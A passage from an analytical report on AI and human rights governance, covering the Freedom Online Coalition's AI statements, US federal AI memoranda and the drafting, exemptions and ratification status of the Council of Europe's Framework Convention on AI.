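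Before using the software, the ministry must identify and address its risks, and it must not deploy the software if those risks are incompatible with human rights. It might test the software on realistic local claims, check whether the training data resembles the people who actually apply, and compare errors across ethnic groups and between disabled and other claimants. But the statement introduces such steps with "may include", so a ministry could present a short memo as its assessment. A dated report, finished before launch and giving error rates for each group, would be much more convincing.

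The ministry must monitor the software while it is in use. If the risks exceed "an acceptable level" and the ministry can't reduce them enough, it must stop using the software "as soon as is practicable". The ministry decides what is acceptable. It could show good faith by setting a limit beforehand, such as the share of honest claimants whose payments the software wrongly freezes, and recording what it did whenever the software exceeded that limit.

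Investigators need training to understand the software's limits and guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. How often they overrule a high score, and whether they turn out to be right, would show more about whether the training worked than attendance sheets would.

The ministry should publish its policies, disclose high-risk uses, seek feedback, and let people opt out of AI-enabled decisions "when appropriate". It would probably refuse an opt-out here, since dishonest claimants would be the first to take it. That is a fair use of "when appropriate", but the ministry could still list the software, its supplier and its purpose in a public register.

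The ministry should notify claimants when the software leads to a decision against them and give them the information they need to contest it. It should also offer prompt human review and an effective remedy, "if appropriate". The 2020 statement said without qualification that states need to provide an effective remedy for alleged violations, so the newer text is looser on this point. A ministry that violated someone's rights would still have to provide a remedy, at least in a country that has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which requires one. The relevant evidence would be the notification letters, the number and speed of appeals, and the money repaid.

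When buying AI, the ministry should make these practices "necessary preconditions, as appropriate" of the purchase. It might demand documentation of the software and its data, check for labour abuses in the supply chain, and test the seller's claims on its own caseload. But "as appropriate" greatly weakens the requirement, because if the seller refused, citing trade secrets, the ministry could decide that insisting was not appropriate. Its contract would show whether it had secured the right to test the software, publish the results and cancel.

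The Dutch government had already seen such a system fail. Its tax authority used a biased algorithm to check claims for childcare benefit, wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and forced many into debt. The Dutch cyber ambassador, Ernst Noorman, described the failure and his government's response at the UN's annual Internet Governance Forum (IGF), according to the transcript *Open Forum #75 Shaping Global AI Governance Through Multistakeholder Action* (2025). The Netherlands now carries out human rights impact assessments and has a national register of more than a thousand algorithms. Outsiders can check such a register, but they have to take a ministry's word that it trained its staff adequately.

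### The American rules behind the statement

Much of the text comes from rules the Biden administration had written for its own agencies. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, issued memorandum M-24-10 under Biden's 2023 order on AI. It set minimum practices for any system that affected people's rights or safety, including an impact assessment, testing in real conditions, monitoring, staff training, notice to people harmed by a decision, and human review. The FOC statement does not acknowledge the memorandum, but it sets out nearly the same practices, in places almost word for word. Both texts, for example, tell governments to deal with "human-machine teaming issues (such as automation bias)".

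The American drafters left out of the FOC statement the deadline, responsible officials and list of high-risk uses that gave the domestic rules their force. Under the domestic memorandum, federal agencies had to comply by 1 December 2024 or stop using any system that didn't comply, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer and publish a yearly inventory of its AI uses. The memorandum also listed purposes that agencies had to presume were high-risk, and a similar list in the FOC statement would have settled many arguments over the footnote. The FOC works by consensus and can't give orders to its members' ministries, and a stricter draft might well have met an objection.

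Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and in April 2025 OMB replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, which was meant to speed up agencies' adoption of AI. Agencies still had to test "high-impact" systems, assess and monitor them, train staff, and offer human review and appeals, and they had a year to comply. OMB dropped the separate duties to look for algorithmic discrimination, notify people of adverse decisions and offer opt-outs. A US benefits agency would therefore still have to follow much of what the FOC statement recommends, but with less attention to unequal treatment and to telling claimants that a machine was involved.

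### The Risk Management Profile

In July 2024, two months before Blinken's announcement, the State Department published a longer guide, the Risk Management Profile for Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights. The department wrote it with the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that develops technical standards. The Profile was voluntary and intended for governments, companies and civil society groups around the world.

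The Profile builds on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, which many companies already used. The framework divides risk management into four functions: "govern", which means assigning responsibility and setting policy; "map", which means identifying the setting in which a system will operate and the people it may affect; "measure", which means assessing the risks; and "manage", which means deciding what to fix, accept or abandon. NIST left organisations to decide which harms mattered most. The State Department used international human rights as the basis for that decision, and recommended actions to protect those rights under each function.

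In the invented benefits office, governing would mean naming an official who can switch the software off. Mapping would mean listing the rights at stake and talking to claimants, including those who can't easily use a website. The staff would then measure how often the software wrongly flags each group, and manage the results by correcting the software, compensating people or ending the contract. A ministry's engineers and managers can use the Profile as a sequence of steps for meeting the goals in the FOC statement.

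Combining risk management with human rights creates a difficulty, because risk managers reduce harm to a level that an organisation can tolerate, and some human rights don't permit that trade-off. A ministry can't justify discriminating against a few claimants by pointing to the money it saves on the rest. Supporters can reply that officials need a procedure for finding discrimination before they can end it, and that the law itself allows proportionate limits on rights such as privacy. This reply works as long as an organisation treats the law as a limit on what it may accept, rather than weighing violations against benefits.

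Support for the guide has since weakened. The Trump administration closed USAID in 2025 and, in its AI Action Plan that July, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework on which the guide is based.

### Visibility, monitoring and members' own records

Emilie Pradichit of the Manushya Foundation, a human rights group in Southeast Asia, complained in October 2023 that the coalition was known mainly to digital rights groups in Washington. She added that visa rules kept many others away from its meetings, according to Digital Watch's automatically generated summary, *The State of Global Internet Freedom, Thirteen Years On* (2023). The Dutch chair responded in 2024 with regional meetings in Accra, São Paulo and Taipei. These don't seem to have solved the problem, because in June 2025 a participant from Ecuador told the coalition that some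 governments still did not know it existed. Noorman replied that he raised its work wherever he travelled, and that governments often spoke more frankly about internet shutdowns in private.

Even if the coalition were better known, it would have little means of checking whether members did what they had agreed. Members promise to report on their own efforts, chiefly through the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN member states examine one another's human rights records every few years. In July 2024 the secretariat was only proposing to try this, with Italy. When the steering committee met nine days after Blinken's announcement, it noted the launch of the AI statement but set no task for carrying it out, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #9 2024* (2025).

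Defenders of the coalition see its statements as a way for officials to persuade others in their own governments. Alissa Starzak of the internet company Cloudflare argued in 2023 that officials from one part of a government could take a human rights position back to colleagues who had other priorities. A study that the coalition discussed in 2024 also found the statements useful for this, but recommended more specific calls to action. The AI statement is more specific than most, since an official could turn its seven measures into a checklist. Nobody has shown that a ministry changed or cancelled a system because of it.

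Some members' conduct has also embarrassed the coalition. Juan Carlos Lara of Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, said in 2023 that one FOC member in the region regularly bought commercial spyware. In July 2024 the steering committee discussed a reported internet shutdown in Kenya, which the Dutch mission there said was a single incident. The United States also raised developments in Tunisia, another member. The secretariat found that the only step the rules provided was a procedure for ending membership, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #7 2024* (2025). Estonia preferred to talk to an offending government first, which is sensible if the coalition has any influence over that government.

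Adeboye Adegoke of Paradigm Initiative, an African digital rights group, explained how the conduct of leading members affects other countries. When he challenged surveillance in Nigeria years earlier, a minister answered that "even the US government is doing it". He welcomed Biden's restrictions on the US government's use of spyware because officials could no longer give that answer. By the same reasoning, a government can now cite the US decision to drop some of its AI safeguards.

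On 17 December 2024, four days after Donahoe left office, the steering committee discussed its failure to agree on a statement about repression in Venezuela. The Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #12 2024* (2025) records the US representative as saying that shaping global norms was of "limited value-add" for the United States and that the coalition should react faster to events. Biden was still president, and Blinken had presented the AI statement as an achievement three months earlier.

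### The 2025 statement and the American withdrawal

The Netherlands and Germany led the next statement on AI, together with the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law. They had planned to ask individual governments to sign if consensus failed, and the Freedom Online Coalition's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025) came out in June with individual signatories. It had 21 endorsements at its launch and now has the support of 24 members, including Canada, France, Germany, Mexico and the United Kingdom, plus Taiwan as an observer. The United States and Ghana did not sign, although a senior Ghanaian official spoke in support at the launch.

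The 2025 text goes further. Its signatories call on governments to refrain from "developing, deploying, or exporting" AI that can predictably be used to undermine human rights, whereas resolution 78/265 dealt only with use. The text also covers AI's environmental impact and the power of technology companies, and it does not exclude national security. The coalition had to choose between wide support and a stronger text. All its members backed the American draft, which excluded national security and contained qualifiers, while just over half support the 2025 text.

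American diplomats kept attending the steering committee until at least 4 December 2025. On 7 January 2026 Trump signed a memorandum ordering the government to leave 66 international bodies, and the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists the coalition among them. Rubio said the bodies "actively seek to constrain American sovereignty", according to TechRadar's *US withdraws from internet freedom bodies it deems "wasteful, ineffective and harmful"*. This is a weak complaint about the FOC, because its statements are not binding and any member can block one issued in the coalition's name. The United States gave formal notice on 10 February 2026, according to the Freedom Online Coalition (2026), and is no longer a member. The coalition said it regretted the decision and would welcome the United States back.

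In *Trump Ends America’s Leadership on Internet Freedom*, Komaitis (2026) expected the coalition to survive but to carry less weight without the United States, which could back a joint position with its influence over trade, security and aid. He credited the FOC's 2022 statement on Iran with helping to press technology companies to give protesters ways around the internet blackout.

Switzerland chairs the coalition in 2026, and its task force on AI took part in that year's summit in India. In July 2026 a further statement welcomed the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and urged governments not to use AI for unlawful surveillance or censorship, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The listed endorsers were current and former members of the advisory network, who can speak more freely than governments but do not control government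 agencies.

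## Joining the Council of Europe's AI treaty

On 5 September 2024, a year to the day after Donahoe took office, the United States signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is the first international AI treaty that legally binds the states that join it. A framework convention sets general duties and lets the parties choose the laws and measures to fulfil them. This one gives them the most freedom in dealing with private companies, largely because the United States insisted on it.

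### How a non-member came to negotiate

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union, and its members include Turkey, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The United States is only an observer, but it had ratified an earlier Council of Europe treaty, the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, in 2006.

The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers opened the AI treaty talks to the EU and to interested countries that shared its aims. Eleven non-members took part, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). They could not vote, but they had leverage because the organisation's secretary general, Marija Pejčinović Burić, wanted a standard "supported by states in different continents", as Agence Europe's *Council of Europe adopts first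 international treaty on regulating AI* reported. A treaty without the United States would also not have reached most of the leading AI companies.

Much of the work on the treaty was done before Donahoe became envoy in September 2023. A first committee began studying the idea in 2019, and its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, took over in 2022 to draft the text, according to the Council of Europe. By September 2023, the committee had settled its working methods and was negotiating from a full draft. The talks ended in March 2024, the Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. Agence Europe's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe's Framework Convention* lists ten parties that signed that day: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United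 States and the EU.

### The closed drafting group

The first dispute was over who could watch the drafting. In September 2022 the committee assigned the drafting to a group limited to potential parties to the treaty, which excluded the campaign groups that attended the committee's full meetings as observers. Six of them, including AlgorithmWatch and Fair Trials, asked to attend, even if only to listen. Four member states supported closer observation, but the committee upheld its decision in January 2023, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023).

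The news site Euractiv reported that the United States had asked for the closed group to keep countries' positions from becoming public. The report, quoted in Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, also alleged that the committee never formally took the decision and that the secretariat wrote it into the minutes under American pressure. This contradicts the official minutes, in which the chair, the Swiss diplomat Thomas Schneider, treats the decision as properly made by the committee. Euractiv's sources were anonymous, so the question remains open.

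Schneider argued that Council of Europe negotiators had never opened every step of a treaty to everyone. As a compromise, the full committee would meet before and after each drafting session. Observers would receive the new text within days, with reasons for the changes, and could propose amendments. Observers who see only the result can't tell which government weakened a clause, though governments do bargain more freely in private. Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023) argued that the closed sessions also conflicted with the committee's own terms of reference.

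All of this happened before Donahoe became envoy. In October 2023, during her tenure, seven members of Congress raised the complaint in a letter to Blinken, urging the US delegation to support full participation by civil society (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2023), but the drafting group stayed closed.

### What the treaty requires

The drafters wanted each party to apply its existing obligations to AI, as Donahoe and Metzger had also recommended. They did not intend to create any new human rights. Article 1 of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) requires parties to "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, graduated by how severe and how likely the harm is. The word "maintain" means that a government that considers its present laws sufficient need not pass new ones.

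Article 2 takes its definition of AI from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The definition covers systems that infer from their input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It excludes simpler software that only follows rules written by people, so a benefits office could avoid the treaty by scoring claims with a hand-written formula, even if the formula were as unfair as an AI system.

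The treaty's general duties, in Articles 4 and 5, are to keep AI consistent with human rights and to protect courts, elections and public debate from its misuse. Articles 7 to 13 add seven principles: dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. Some governments had pushed to turn rights such as data protection into looser "principles", according to *EU's AI ambitions at risk*, a Euractiv article of June 2023. In December 2023 the draft still had two rival versions of the preamble's line on privacy, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The final line refers to privacy rights and data protection "as applicable and conferred" by other agreements, wording that the United States, which has no general data protection law, could accept.

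The articles on remedies are more concrete. Under Article 14, governments must ensure that systems that could significantly affect human rights are documented, that affected people get enough information to contest a decision, and that they can complain to an authority. Article 15 requires procedural safeguards, which may include human review, and requires that people be told when they are dealing with a machine. The drafters thought that a chatbot on a government website would probably need such a notice. But each party decides which effects count as "significant", and must provide remedies only where its other international obligations already require them.

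Article 16 requires parties to have measures to identify, prevent and monitor risks throughout a system's life, with testing before first use "where appropriate". Each party must also assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban, but a government that makes this assessment and imposes neither has complied. Resolution 78/265 used stronger wording, calling on states to stop using some systems, but it was not binding.

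Enforcement rests mostly with the parties. Each must set up or designate an independent oversight body (Article 26) and report on its progress within two years of joining (Article 24). A Conference of the Parties can discuss the reports and make non-binding recommendations. There is no court, and parties settle disputes by negotiation. Even so, the treaty requires independent oversight, which neither the UN resolution nor the Freedom Online Coalition's statement does. David Fairchild, a Canadian diplomat, said that most countries had no AI legislation when the talks began, so the negotiators had to create a minimum standard rather than raise an existing one. He thought the treaty could have been either stronger or weaker, according to Digital Watch's *The 1st international treaty on AI and Human Rights* (2024).

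### Should the treaty bind companies?

The longest dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The first draft applied only to AI operated by the public sector, but some delegations wanted to include companies, and by January 2024 the talks had reached a stalemate. According to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), the United States led an effort to limit the obligations to public bodies and, together with Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom, threatened not to sign otherwise. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* reported that the dispute continued into the last session in March.

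American officials justified their position as protecting innovation. Allison Peters, a deputy assistant secretary in DRL, said after the signing that the United States did not want regulation that "cracks down on innovation", and that the treaty left companies free to create new systems. Three technology trade groups made a more detailed case to Blinken in SIIA's *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024). They wrote that Congress was still debating its own rules, and that binding duties from abroad could conflict with the voluntary commitments AI companies had made to the White House. They also feared discrimination against American firms, noting that five of the six companies the EU had singled out under its Digital Markets Act were American and none were European.

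The first argument had some merit, because a president who accepted binding duties for companies would have needed Congress to pass laws it had not yet agreed on. The fear of European control was less justified, because the Council of Europe does not run the Digital Markets Act and no treaty could have bound the United States without its consent. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, greeted the signing with the words "Europe's AI Act is going global", which did little to calm such fears.

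The Commission opposed the American proposal because it would leave human rights unprotected in the private sector, according to Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector*. More than 90 civil society groups asked for the treaty to treat the public and private sectors equally in an open letter, which ARTICLE 19 published as *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*. The seven members of Congress also wanted the treaty to cover companies, and quoted the Biden administration's own statement that voluntary commitments were "only a first step". Australia's cyber ambassador, Brendan Dowling, later gave perhaps the best reason for including companies, which was that governments had trusted software and social media firms to protect people's rights and had learned "the hard way" that they would not.

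The compromise is in Article 3. A party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private activity, it must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the treaty's obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. The drafters accepted that voluntary measures could be enough, though they expected governments to do more as their approach to regulating companies developed.

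The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the text did not cover the public and private sectors "to an equal extent", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, describes most private activity as exempt and expects this to limit the treaty's effect. "Exempt" is slightly too strong, because a government that ignored the risks from companies' AI would break the treaty, though one that only encouraged companies to adopt a code of conduct might well comply. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) objects that such unclear wording makes the law less predictable, which matters more because private firms develop so much of the technology.

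### Security, defence and research

Defence was the simplest exemption to settle. The Council of Europe's founding statute puts national defence outside the organisation's scope, and the drafters copied that wording into Article 3.

The national security exemption was more contentious. A party need not apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that these still respect international law and democratic institutions. The United States had reason to favour this exemption, since it left national security out of its FOC statement in the same month, but it does not seem to have explained its position publicly. It was also not the only influence on the treaty's exemptions. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* traced them to the European Commission's wish to align the treaty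 with the EU's AI Act, and called them much broader than those in the Act.

The open letter's signatories rejected any blanket exemption for national security. AlgorithmWatch, one of the groups behind it, warned that governments could apply the national security label to face recognition in public places, border controls or the scanning of social media profiles. The drafters tried to address this concern in the explanatory report, which states that the treaty covers ordinary police work, including work on threats to public security, unless national security is at stake, and that exempt activities must still be lawful, necessary and proportionate. The distinction is reasonable, but each government applies it to its own activities. Once a government has classed a system as a matter of national security, the treaty no longer requires it to let the independent overseer examine that system.

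The research exemption covers systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Mauricio Gibson, a British official, described that condition as a safeguard against exempting all research. A company could still train a powerful model for months without the treaty applying, as long as its tests did not put anyone's rights at risk.

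Digital Watch also reported during the talks that negotiators had removed provisions on health, the environment, trust in AI and human oversight. The final text mentions all four. Oversight appears in Article 8 and trust in Article 12. The environment appears in the preamble and in Article 19, under which governments must seek public discussion of important questions about AI. Health appears only in the preamble, which creates no duties.

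### A police force and an employer

Suppose a police force and a warehouse company buy the same face recognition software. The police use it to find suspects in street footage, and the company uses it to check whether workers are at their posts. The software misidentifies dark-skinned people more often than others, so the police wrongly arrest some people and the company wrongly disciplines some workers.

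If their country has joined the treaty and it is in force, all the duties apply because the police are a public authority. The government must have measures to assess the software's risks, give the people arrested enough information to challenge the match, let them complain, and put the system under independent oversight. But if the search concerns a suspected foreign spy, the government could invoke national security and apply none of these duties.

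The worker's protection depends on the country. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's obligations to private actors, so a worker there should get much the same protection as the suspect. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without specifying them in its declaration. A government that took the same option could rely on its existing employment law, which may already forbid discrimination but might not require the company to tell workers how the software identified them. If the police hired the company to run their street cameras, the full treaty would apply to that contract but not to the warehouse cameras.

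### What the American signature meant

Signing committed the United States to very little. It did not require the government to assess any AI system, create an oversight body or regulate any company. Under customary international law, a country that has signed a treaty should not defeat the treaty's purpose while deciding whether to ratify it, but the country can end that duty by announcing that it will not join.

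A president normally needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty, and Biden does not appear to have sent this one to the Senate. Presidents have joined some agreements without a Senate vote when existing law allowed the government to carry them out. The treaty's phrase "adopt or maintain" might have supported that route, though a hostile Congress would probably have objected. The United States would then have had to deposit its ratification in Strasbourg, declare how it would deal with companies, and help pay for the Conference of the Parties.

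The United States could also have used the treaty's one permitted reservation, which is for federal countries. The treaty would still have bound the federal government, but on matters within the states' jurisdiction, Washington might only have had to recommend the provisions to them. Since states and cities run most American police forces, the reservation could have exempted much of the country's policing from the treaty's binding duties.

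### Who spoke for the United States

Peters, of DRL, gave the fullest American explanation of the treaty at the Internet Governance Forum on 15 December 2024, two days after Donahoe left office. Peters valued a shared standard for democracies and a way to exchange good practice, as the cybercrime convention had provided. The published accounts of the negotiations do not name Donahoe, and the letters from Congress and industry went to Blinken. She may have advised on the treaty, since she was in office for the final talks and the signature, and it fits her long-standing views. But the visible credit and the responsibility for the American position on companies belong to the State Department as a whole, and particularly to DRL.

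### Signed but not in force

The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. As of 23 October 2026, it had 21 signatories, 20 states and the EU, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Only the EU had ratified it, at a meeting in Chișinău on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU counts toward the five but is not a Council of Europe member, so at least three of the other four ratifications must come from members. The EU will apply the treaty's obligations to companies through its AI Act.

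The same database still lists the United States as a signatory that has neither ratified the treaty nor made a declaration about companies. Peters had told the forum that these priorities were "bipartisan in nature" and would outlast the change of government. The Trump administration does not seem to have announced a decision on the treaty, but it has rejected international governance of AI and left the FOC, so ratification is very unlikely while it holds office.

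The Europeans therefore accepted a weaker clause on companies partly to win over the United States, which has not joined. They did gain the signatures of the United Kingdom, Israel, Canada and Japan, which had taken the American side. Canada and Japan signed after Trump returned to office. None of the four has ratified. If the fifth ratification came in December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027.
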